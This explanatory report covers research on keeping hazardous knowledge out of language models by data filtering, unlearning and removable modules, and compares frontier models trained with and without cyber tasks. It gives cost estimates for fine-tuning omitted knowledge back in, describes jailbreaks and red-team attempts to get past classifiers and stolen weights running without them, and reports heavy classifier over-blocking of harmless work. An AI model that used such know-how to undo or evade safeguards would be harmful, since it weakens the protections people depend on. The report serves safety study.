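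Filtering had a smaller advantage over unlearning than in the biology experiments. At 1.8 billion parameters, recovering the lost medical performance took 13 times as many tokens after token replacement as after RMU, a leading unlearning method, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. The gap between the two studies is hard to interpret because they covered different subjects and used different unlearning methods, and Rathi and Radford measured recovery by loss instead of test questions.

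Filters also depend on accurate labels. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A lab with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend with scale might eventually reverse, because a large enough model could learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses. Gu and colleagues' finding that larger models learn rarer facts gives this some support. The trend did not reverse in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, but frontier models are far larger.

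### Protein models trained without viruses

Protein language models work on strings of amino acids instead of words. They learn to fill in hidden amino acids, and biologists use them to predict how mutations affect proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full dataset and others on a version without viral proteins. The widest filter removed 4.8 percent of the entries.

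The team scored each model by the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements of mutations. The table shows how much that correlation rose from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Gain without filter | Gain with viral proteins removed | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% |

Making the filtered model about 375 times larger gave it nearly the full benefit of scale everywhere except on viral proteins, which it had never trained on. Few results separate the effect of scale from that of domain choice so clearly. The share of the benefit it kept on viral proteins is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 13 to 60 percent, but it is probably above zero, so some of what the model learned from other proteins probably carried over.

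Most of the average decline came from worse predictions about retroviruses, the family on which the unfiltered models did best. For every other family, the team could not be confident that filtering had any effect on mutation prediction. They also trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped well short of the usual length of training for this type of model, while the effect of filtering was still growing.

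Restoring a filtered model's ability to predict hidden amino acids in viral proteins was cheap. The next table shows the computation, in exaFLOPs (10^18 arithmetic operations), and the dollar cost of bringing its predictions back to the unfiltered model's level. The dollar figures for the smaller models are based on the rate that Maiwald and colleagues used for the largest.

| Parameters | Compute to recover (exaFLOPs) | Approximate cost |
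|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $13–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

Recovering mutation prediction in the largest model took less compute, 4.8 to 7.1 exaFLOPs, which cost about $16 to $23. Recovery slightly worsened the models' predictions about non-viral proteins.

Refilling costs more for larger models, but so does pretraining. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, pretraining the 3-billion-parameter model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, or some $19,000 at the same rate. Refilling it took less than half a percent of that.

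It isn't clear whether the number of tokens needed to recover, as a share of pretraining, grows or shrinks as models get larger. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more tokens, while Rathi and Radford found that they needed fewer in proportion to pretraining. The results may disagree because Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount.

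### Confining a subject to removable parameters

A lab that relies on data filtering has to pretrain twice to get one model with virology knowledge and one without. Some researchers instead train once on all the data, steer what the model learns about the sensitive subject into a separate set of parameters, and delete those parameters from the public version.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology could be removed afterward. They reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer for biology. Batches of text from articles labeled as biology changed only those parameters. For some of the other text, the team switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

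With this method, the model then needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology. Models trained on filtered data needed 85 to 92 million, depending on how strict the filter was, and a model treated with RMU needed 13 million. The method took about 5 percent more compute than ordinary training to reach the same level of general performance.

The main advantage of confining a subject to reserved parameters is that the method tolerates missing labels. Once those parameters begin to specialize, unlabeled text on the same subject mostly changes them too. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish, while leaving 144 million Spanish tokens unlabeled. The final model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is equivalent to less than 1 percent of the unlabeled text leaking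 into the rest of the network. A filter would have left all the unlabeled Spanish in the ordinary training data.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once with a method called GRAM. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The operator can switch each module on or off, so one training run yields a version for each kind of customer. Filtering would have needed a separate run for each of the five versions in their main comparison. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering on both removed and retained subjects, and removal became more effective as the models grew.

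When half the training text had no labels, GRAM removed subjects more thoroughly than filtering did. Roland and colleagues measured how much of its training an ordinary model needed to match the altered model on the removed subjects. It needed 60 percent to match the GRAM model and 85 percent to match the filtered one. Even GRAM's removal was much weaker than what Rathi and Radford achieved. Each subject made up only about 0.25 percent of the training text, so the ordinary model had probably learned little that was specific to it.

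All these figures are based on text loss in models that had no post-training. Anthropic, which had a researcher on Roland's team, says it has not used GRAM in any Claude model or tested it at frontier scale. It also warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

Both methods require training from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to mixture-of-experts models that had already been trained. These models pass each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks, called experts. The researchers added new experts, trained the model to send hazardous text to them, and then removed those experts. On one version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points.

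The models then went through 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The WMDP-Bio score of the version with the experts removed rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. The score of a version treated with RMU rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, nearly back to the original 83.2. Ordinary fine-tuning is a mild test, though, so this is weak evidence of how long the removal would last against someone trying to reverse it.

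### Training against a subject

Filtering a subject out of the training data does nothing to slow the model down if someone teaches it the subject later. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make that later learning slower. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining text and set aside the most medical ones. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they inserted one that made the model assign lower probability to those set-aside documents.

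They then counted how many million tokens of medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered model's loss on medical papers.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

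Suppression multiplied the required training by about 3 in the smallest model and by about 20 in the largest, though the largest model's slightly different settings make the two not fully comparable. General performance barely changed. Biology performance fell more, although in the largest model suppression reduced it less than token filtering did.

The protection is tiny in absolute terms. The 2.09 million tokens are 0.010 percent of the model's pretraining text, and processing them would cost about four cents at the rate Maiwald and colleagues used. Matching the loss on medical papers did not fully restore performance, since the suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered one at the end of the longest runs. Glarou and Jaggi did not test models above about a billion parameters or any hazardous subject.

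Teaching a model falsehoods does not seem to work. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology texts late in training and found no clear benefit over filtering. The false texts often raised scores on the biology test, possibly because they made the model more familiar with how such questions look.

### Why filtering is durable and still cheap to undo

Unlearning appears to hide a subject more than it removes it. When researchers fine-tune an unlearned model, its loss on the subject drops steeply almost at once, which suggests that most of the knowledge was still in the parameters. A filtered model's loss falls gradually because the model has to learn the material for the first time. This is why filtering and the variants that build on it last longer than other safeguards for open-weight models.

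Learning one subject still takes little training compared with pretraining, because a filtered model already knows language and general science and lacks only one body of facts. The strict filter in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments removed about 8 percent of documents, or around 40 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Most of that text was harmless or only loosely related to the target subject. The fine-tuning tests used 300 million tokens, less than 1 percent of the amount removed, but those tokens were concentrated on the subject.

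| Subject and model | Method | Training to recover | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, 254 million parameters | Strict filtering | 92 million tokens | 2.5% |
| Viral proteins, 3 billion | Filtering | 14–24 exaFLOPs | 0.25–0.4% |
| Dual-use biology, 6.9 billion | Filtering | up to about 300 million tokens | up to 0.06% |
| Medicine, 1 billion | Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million tokens | 0.010% |
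| Medicine, 1 billion | Filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |

The shares differ by a factor of about 5,000, partly because each team defined recovery differently. A model can close some of the gap in loss on medical papers just by learning how such papers are written, but it needs facts to answer difficult questions. Saying that a safeguard "resists" some number of tokens therefore means little without naming the subject and the test.

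Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the safeguard on the 6.9-billion-parameter models would cost less than $100 in computing, given suitable text. No one has measured this cost for a frontier model. If restoring knowledge of viral proteins or dual-use biology took the same share of the pretraining cost in a model that cost $100 million to pretrain, it would cost roughly $60,000 to $400,000. A hobbyist couldn't afford that, but a government or a well-funded company could.

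The main obstacle may be training data rather than computing, however. O'Brien and colleagues argue that anyone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can easily run a few thousand more, but that good training text is much harder to get. They note that the WMDP tests and accompanying data cost more than $200,000 to build. Genuinely dangerous material would presumably require rarer expertise. The dollar figures for the protein models don't include the cost of data.

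In a post on the forum LessWrong, O'Brien wrote that filtering is not a sufficient safeguard by itself for open-weight models, because people can fine-tune them on the missing material or put it in the prompt. O'Brien also worried that companies were treating filtering as a robust solution.

When a company keeps a model's parameters private, outsiders can't freely train the missing subject back in, so their main way around the filtering is to supply the information in the prompt. The company can still add the subject back whenever it wants. Rathi and Radford suggest that a developer could offer a filtered model to the public and restore the missing subject for approved users, without pretraining a second model. If restoring a subject takes little training, its absence from one of a lab's models is weak evidence about what the lab could offer soon afterward.

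## Frontier models trained without cybersecurity tasks

In 2026 Anthropic kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of some commercial models, while other models it released that year were exceptionally good at such tasks. Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to an experiment on leaving a domain out of a frontier model's training. It is only a natural experiment, because the models also differ in release date and probably in size.

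Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks, which suggests it left out post-training exercises rather than the kind of material the filtering experiments removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists filtering among the steps used to prepare the training data, but does not mention removing text about security. Opus 5 probably trained on plenty of public writing about software flaws, without practice in applying it.

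### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 5

In 2025, by contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 for defensive security work, such as finding and fixing flaws in code.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better than its earlier models at attacking software, and gave access only to selected organizations. The company attributed these skills to general gains in code, reasoning and autonomy. While training its next model, Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them without lowering other abilities. Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards* describes the model's cyber skills as less advanced than those of Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was a less capable model, so its cyber skills would probably have been weaker even without the experiment. Nobody outside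 Anthropic can tell whether the experiment worked, because they have no version of Opus 4.7 trained without it for comparison.

Anthropic then moved from reducing cybersecurity skills to leaving cyber tasks out of training. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, published in July, it wrote that it had intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on these tasks, but that Opus 5 had still improved substantially at them by becoming more capable in general.

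Mythos 5 came out in June, between those two releases. Anthropic offers its Mythos-class models as Fable, which has extra safeguards and is for general use, and as Mythos, which has fewer safeguards and is for approved users. Opus 5 comes close to Fable 5 in most kinds of work, so Mythos 5 is a useful comparison for Opus 5's cyber skills.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attack on software usually requires the skill to find a flaw and then the skill to develop an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) warns against treating these two skills as one, and the Opus 5 results show why.

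Anthropic ran several tests with its usual safeguards switched off:

- OSS-Fuzz, an internal test, gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects. The model must find a flaw and develop it as far as it can. Any score above zero means that it at least caused a memory-related crash, and the top score means that it took control of what the program does next.
- The Firefox test supplies known crashes from an old version of the browser and asks for a working exploit against its JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's normal protections missing. Each model gets 250 trials.
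- ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Each model gets 410 runs.
- CyScenarioBench, built by the firm Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in many stages on a simulated network. Anthropic used nine of its challenges.

A simple way to compare the results is to ask how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 was covered by Opus 5:

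share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

For full Firefox exploits, this is (52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 / 79.6, or 55 percent.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox, trials with at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
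| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox, trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with the top score | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 had nearly caught up with Mythos 5 at starting an attack, but was further behind at finishing one. In the Firefox test, Opus 4.8 turned 13 percent of its partly successful trials into full exploits, compared with 60 percent for Opus 5 and 98 percent for Mythos 5.

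The shares do not depend much on the choice of scale. A gain from 80 to 90 percent can be harder than one from 40 to 50, and log-odds reflect this by giving more weight to gains near 0 and 100 percent. In log-odds, the shares are 98 percent for any success on OSS-Fuzz, 56 percent for full Firefox exploits and 45 percent for CyScenarioBench.

The 99 percent figure is less impressive than it looks, because OSS-Fuzz may no longer contain flaws that a stronger model would find and a weaker one would miss. Four models scored within about three points of each other, which suggests a ceiling. Mythos Preview had already scored on about 77 percent of targets in April, according to figures collected by R&D World. Mythos 5.1, the September successor to Mythos 5, scored on 78.7 percent, slightly less than either Mythos 5 or Opus 5, although it was much better at exploits.

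The Firefox test gives the model crashes to start from, so partial progress on it is an early step in exploitation rather than evidence of skill at finding flaws. Anthropic also describes the partial scores as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but that claim rests mainly on one other test, which may be near the limit of what it can measure.

Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, which would make it easier for Opus 5 to catch up. Epoch AI notes that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the world's most heavily checked programs, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Flaws recorded at 21 organizations rose to 262 percent above their 2025 level in May, but Anthropic's program for selected partners included up to $100 million in credits, so some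 of the increase may come from people looking harder.

### How much came without cyber training

Sonnet 5 is a weaker model from the same year as Opus 5. Anthropic says it did not optimize Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity either, and attributes whatever cyber skill the model has to general capability. The company reports no targeted cyber training for three models, which are, from least to most generally capable, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. They produced 0, 2 and 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, respectively, and completed 3.3, 24.4 and 33.7 percent of the CyScenarioBench challenges.

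If Anthropic's account is accurate, a model can improve greatly in a domain that its lab left out of its training tasks. Opus 5 still lagged in exploitation, but even there it produced 131 full Firefox exploits, about six times as many as the 22 from Opus 4.8, which was released two months earlier.

The remaining gap is harder to explain by general ability, because Opus 5 and Mythos 5 performed about equally well in some closely related work. In Anthropic's tests of AI engineering, Opus 5 made one piece of low-level code run 449 times faster, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5. It also sped up an already optimized program for training language models by a factor of 14, compared with 8 for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 did better at writing a compiler, passing 85 percent of the harder tests, compared with 81 percent for Opus 5.

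If Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are roughly equal in general ability, then about 44 of the nearly 80 points between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in the Firefox result came with general improvement. The other 36 must come from some other difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. The lack of cyber tasks in Opus 5's training is one possible explanation, but only if Anthropic trained Mythos 5 on such tasks.

All these numbers are somewhat uncertain. In the 250 Firefox trials, a model can look through the crashes and choose which to pursue, so many trials may end with the same flaw and the set does not represent 250 different problems. The CyScenarioBench scores depend on which challenges the tester includes. Epoch AI, using an earlier Anthropic announcement, lists 16.6 percent for Opus 4.8 and 36.7 percent for Mythos 5, well below the 24.4 and 47.0 percent in the table. It is therefore safer to compare scores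 within one set of results than across sets.

### Results from the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic also gave early checkpoints of Opus 5 to the UK AI Security Institute, which found a smaller difference. The institute uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model starts with some access and must reach a goal. It allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

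| Cyber range | Result for Opus 5 | Comparison with the Mythos models |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, a company network | Finished 8 of 10 attempts | Comparable |
| Doing Life, a similar network with basic defenses | Reached step 22 of 23 at best | One step further at best, fewer steps on average |
| Cooling Tower, an industrial control system | Captured 3 of 5 flags at best | More steps on average than Mythos 5, fewer than Mythos Preview |

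Mythos Preview is the only one of these models that has finished Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It did better on that range than its successor, so small differences between these models should not carry much weight.

The ranges contain weaknesses that are common in real networks, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Success probably depends more on exploring patiently and keeping track of many steps than on inventing an exploit for a well-defended program. Opus 5 is strong at other long tasks like this, which may be why it kept up with the Mythos models on the ranges.

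This explanation doesn't fit the results on CyScenarioBench, which also tests long sequences of steps but where Opus 5 closed only 41 percent of the gap. That benchmark includes defensive monitoring that responds to the attack, while the institute's ranges only record suspicious activity. The harder conditions might favor Mythos 5, but chance is also a reasonable explanation because the comparison covers only nine challenges and three ranges.

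The institute also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview, The Decoder reported. Two labs would be likely to reach a similar level if cyber skill were a by-product of general improvement in models, but also if both had trained for it.

### Opus 5.5 closes the gap

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, 2026, two months after Opus 5. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation Anthropic reported.

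Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, reports that the model built a full exploit in 98.0 percent of Firefox trials and in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench. Mythos 5.1 also reached the top score on 17 OSS-Fuzz targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5.

If Anthropic again avoided cyber tasks, general improvement closed the exploitation gap within a single release, and leaving the tasks out delayed the skill by a few months at most. If Anthropic instead started training on them, the result shows how quickly a lab can add a neglected skill to an already strong model.

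Anthropic has not made clear which of these happened. In the summary at the front of the Opus 5 card, it stated that it had not specifically trained the model for cyber tasks, but the Opus 5.5 summary has no such statement. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the model as equal to Fable 5.1 on most work, which is consistent with either explanation.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a set of summaries for each model, also doesn't show whether Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were trained on cyber tasks. It describes their training data in general terms, such as public information from the internet and text generated by other models (Anthropic, 2026). The summary for Opus 5 uses nearly the same words and leaves out the decision to avoid cyber tasks, so a missing mention in this source is not evidence that a model did or did not train on them.

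The same uncertainty applies to the Mythos models. The Mythos 5.1 card describes the model's training data and its cyber results but doesn't connect the two. In the cyber section of the Opus 5 card, Anthropic compares Opus 5 with Mythos 5 on many tests but doesn't say how it trained Mythos 5. Without that information, readers can't use the share of the gap that Opus 5 closed to estimate the effect of omitting cyber tasks from training. If Anthropic trained neither model on cyber tasks, omitting them explains none of the difference between the two.

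### Were the Mythos skills trained?

One outside researcher, writing in April 2026 without inside information, guessed that Anthropic had used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks. On this account, a larger pretrained model brought modest gains in many domains, and the cyber training caused the exceptional jump in cybersecurity.

The argument is mostly that cybersecurity suits reinforcement learning well. Checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one, so the reward is verifiable. Open-source software offers an almost unlimited supply of practice targets. Anthropic had already built the tools and isolated computers needed to train coding agents, and its safety tests had given it experience with cyber tasks that it could turn into training environments. Its models could also program well enough to succeed occasionally from the start, which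 reinforcement learning requires.

All of this shows only that Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview this way. The evidence that it did is that the model's cyber scores rose enormously, while its coding scores rose substantially and most others rose less. In the researcher's experience, a large jump in one ability usually comes from training aimed at it.

The later results for Opus 5 weaken that inference. It produced 99 full exploits on ExploitBench, up from 2 for the previous generation, and Anthropic says it avoided cyber tasks throughout training. A full exploit takes many steps, so a moderate improvement at each step can produce a sudden rise in the final score. If Anthropic's statement is true and its definition of a cyber task is reasonable, a large jump is possible without targeted training. Mythos Preview had also improved on many benchmarks outside cybersecurity, and Anthropic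 (2026) called its gains over Opus 4.6 a "striking leap."

One detail in Epoch AI's analysis gives the rival account some support. The analysis combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, into a single index, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent interval from 3 to 13 months. But some testers had used an earlier checkpoint of the model, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. If both came from the same pretrained network, the difference must be due to something late in training rather than to size. Training on cyber tasks could explain it, but so could more practice at ordinary programming and long tasks.

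Neither explanation has been confirmed. The Opus 5 results make the by-product explanation more plausible than it looked in April, because the model got much better at exploitation despite a stated policy of leaving cybersecurity tasks out of its training. But they don't show that Mythos Preview got its skills the same way.

### Size and the meaning of "cyber tasks"

The models in this comparison may differ in size. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic did not disclose Opus 5's parameter count, architecture or training methods. Price is the best available clue to its size. Anthropic charges half as much for Opus 5 as for Fable 5, which is consistent with Opus 5 being smaller, although companies also set prices for other reasons.

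Size could matter more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. Exploiting a modern browser depends on detailed knowledge of how that browser works, much of which is rare in public text. Gu and colleagues found that larger models learn rarer facts, so a smaller model might be worse at exploits than a larger one trained on the same tasks. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz attributes the model's weakness in areas such as offensive cybersecurity partly to the decision to avoid training on cybersecurity tasks. He treats the qualities of a very large model as a separate advantage of the Mythos class.

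Opus 5.5 makes model size look less important. It matched Mythos 5.1 in cybersecurity, yet Anthropic says it costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Running costs depend on both a model's size and how many tokens it uses, so the lower cost doesn't prove that Opus 5.5 is small. But if it is no larger than Opus 5, something other than size limited Opus 5's performance in cybersecurity.

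Anthropic has not defined "cyber task." SecurityWeek described the policy as avoiding training on offensive cyber tasks, but Anthropic's own wording does not include "offensive." The difference matters because much defensive security work is also ordinary programming. A model that learns to trace a crash to its cause or review code for mistakes is practicing how to find vulnerabilities, even if the training isn't labeled as security. If Anthropic excluded only offensive tasks, Opus 5 may have had a lot of relevant practice.

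This would also explain the uneven results. Finding flaws is close to debugging, so coding practice should carry over well. Normal software development rarely involves building a complete exploit, so coding tasks give a model less practice at it. The Opus 5 scores may then reflect transfer from coding, which Anthropic trains heavily, more than general intelligence.

Opus 5 could also have gained some cyber skill from the synthetic data in its training, part of which Anthropic says came from other, unnamed models. If a Mythos model wrote some of the programming examples, Opus 5 may have learned some of that model's habits, even if none of the examples involved an attack.

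### What would separate the two accounts

The best evidence would come from training one copy of a model on cyber tasks and giving a second copy an equal amount of additional coding practice. If both copies reached the level of Mythos 5, cyber skill at that level would be a by-product of other training. If only the copy trained on cyber tasks reached that level, the choice of tasks would matter.

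An easier test would be to plot exploitation scores against coding scores across checkpoints that Anthropic probably already has from Mythos Preview's training. A steady rise in both would favor general improvement as the explanation, while a sudden rise in exploitation alone, starting when a set of cyber environments entered the training mix, would favor direct training.

To infer whether a model was trained on cybersecurity tasks, outsiders could look at how widely its security skills extend. Training on one kind of exploit should help most with similar exploits. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with agents in simulated shops and households. General ability should also help with unfamiliar kinds of security work. This is weaker evidence, since a lab can train on a broad range of tasks, and a generally able model can still lack the specialized knowledge that a particular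 test requires.

Even testers with unusual access have trouble making such judgments. METR, an organization that evaluates models before release, tested Mythos 5.1 and interviewed an Anthropic researcher. The model did so well at speeding up the training of a small language model that METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had optimized its training for similar tasks, but METR could not be certain. A statement from Anthropic about which cyber exercises each model had trained on, and how it defines that category, would be more informative than more benchmark scores.

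## Proposals to use omission as a safety measure, and the objections

Several developers already leave dangerous subjects out of training, mostly in biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, out of the pretraining text for these two open-weight models, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. OpenAI also roughly halved the amount of text it drew from several biology datasets, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). GPT-4o runs only on company servers, so OpenAI evidently thought filtering was worthwhile even where it could also block requests.

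In an experiment published by Anthropic, Chen and colleagues used the same kind of filtering to remove about a third of the harmful capability they tested for. Anthropic's clearest omission from its commercial models is in cybersecurity, where it kept tasks out of the training of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Developers of biological models have left viruses out of their training data. The Arc Institute trained Evo 2, an open model of DNA, without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. EvolutionaryScale trained the open version of its protein model, ESM3, without viral sequences or sequences from a US government list of dangerous pathogens and toxins.

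Some biosecurity researchers propose tiered access, which would control the data instead of the model. Most biological data would stay open, but only approved researchers could get the small part that links a pathogen's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. This would also make omission harder to reverse, because someone trying to restore a missing subject usually has more trouble finding good data than paying for computing.

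Governments have mostly encouraged omission without requiring it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists filtering training data as one possible safety measure, and staff of the UK AI Security Institute helped write the *Deep Ignorance* study. The US government has instead acted on who can use the models. In June 2026, Anthropic temporarily took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Trump administration objected to foreign nationals using them, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs*.

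### The case for omission

The alternative to omission is to train a model on everything and then stop people from using its dangerous skills. A lab can train the model to refuse, and it can run classifiers, which are separate systems that screen conversations and block some of them. In both cases the model still has the skills, and a jailbreak, meaning a prompt or technique that gets past the safeguards, gives a user access to them. Omission avoids this problem because a jailbreak can't give access to a skill the model never learned.

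How much this matters depends on how good the classifiers are and how much skill remains without them. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic had three outside firms try to get past the model's cyber safeguards. One spent roughly 100 hours and completed a single example task, using prompts written specifically for that task. The other two completed none. These safeguards seem hard to beat, which makes omission less urgent. Omission also left much of the skill in place. Even if it explains the whole difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, it reduced the number of full exploits a successful jailbreak could release by only a quarter.

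Theft is a stronger reason to omit a subject from training. Classifiers run on the company's servers, so someone who steals the parameters can run the model without them. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse, but O'Brien and colleagues note that such training has rarely withstood more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning by an attacker. Their filtered models withstood thousands of steps. A thief with suitable text could still restore the subject easily, but would have to find the text first.

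Classifiers can also fail because nobody switched them on. Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A model with no detailed knowledge of these weapons would have been safer during those eleven months.

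The last argument is that omission could benefit ordinary users. A classifier cautious enough to catch most attacks also blocks a lot of harmless work, and a lab might be able to relax it if the model is less dangerous. Fable 5's safeguards show how disruptive heavy blocking can be. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one benchmark, ProgramBench, Fable 5 fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 in 100 percent of cases. Engadget's *Anthropic says Opus 5 can nearly match its top-performing model* lists the safeguards among users' frustrations with Fable.

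### Why Opus 5 blocks less

Opus 5 looks like evidence for this last argument, because Anthropic expects its cyber classifiers to intervene about 85 percent less often than Fable 5's. Zvi Mowshowitz reports a similar drop on FrontierBench, a benchmark of software tasks, where the safety classifiers' trigger rate fell from 42 percent to 5 percent.

But Anthropic changed its rules at the same time. Fable 5's classifiers block searches for vulnerabilities in source code, while Opus 5's allow them. Opus 5's classifiers still block penetration testing (trying to break into a system), writing exploits, and searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source code. Anthropic also reduced false alarms on defensive work such as patching known flaws and responding to incidents.

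The way the classifiers work suggests that these changes explain most of the drop. A probe reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which helps decide whether to block it. Neither step measures how well Opus 5 could carry out the request. With the same rules and users, a less skilled model should therefore trigger about as many blocks as a more skilled one.

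Omission could still have helped indirectly, by making Anthropic more willing to relax the rules. The company calls the new classifiers "proportionally less restrictive", which suggests a link to the model's abilities. It reasoned similarly in biology, where it gave Opus 5 lighter safeguards than Fable 5, citing Opus 5's limits in long, autonomous research.

The rest of the evidence suggests the opposite. Anthropic unblocked the activity at which Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5, saying it wanted to help customers write secure code. That reason would apply equally to Fable 5, and Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic can't make the same change there. Opus 5 also has strict safeguards despite the omission. Anthropic says it based them on Fable 5's because Opus 5 was better at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 and in some cases approached Mythos 5.

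OpenAI's experience suggests that a lab can block few requests without omitting domains from training. The company treats its Sol model as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, and relies on safeguards to manage the risk (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, Sol's classifiers never trigger on FrontierBench.

Anthropic has not published how much each change contributed to the 85 percent drop in interventions. It could find out by running Opus 5's classifiers on Fable 5's traffic. If that also cut interventions by about 85 percent, the new rules would explain the whole drop.

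Blocking requests can also limit the public's access to a capability more than omission does. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, because its classifiers detect those requests and send them to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 without safeguards is far better at these tasks than Opus 4.8. Fable 5's classifiers therefore restricted ordinary users more than leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5's training did. Omission has the advantage only when the classifiers fail or someone steals the model.

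### Objections and replies

In cybersecurity, the strongest objection to omission is transfer, meaning that a model can gain the omitted skills from other training. Opus 5 learned much of what Anthropic had left out, apparently from ordinary coding and general improvement. A lab could omit more, but it would next have to remove debugging and code review, which are among the main reasons customers pay for the model. The objection is weaker in biology. A model can't deduce the measured properties of a particular virus, and in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, filtering largely removed such facts with little harm to other abilities.

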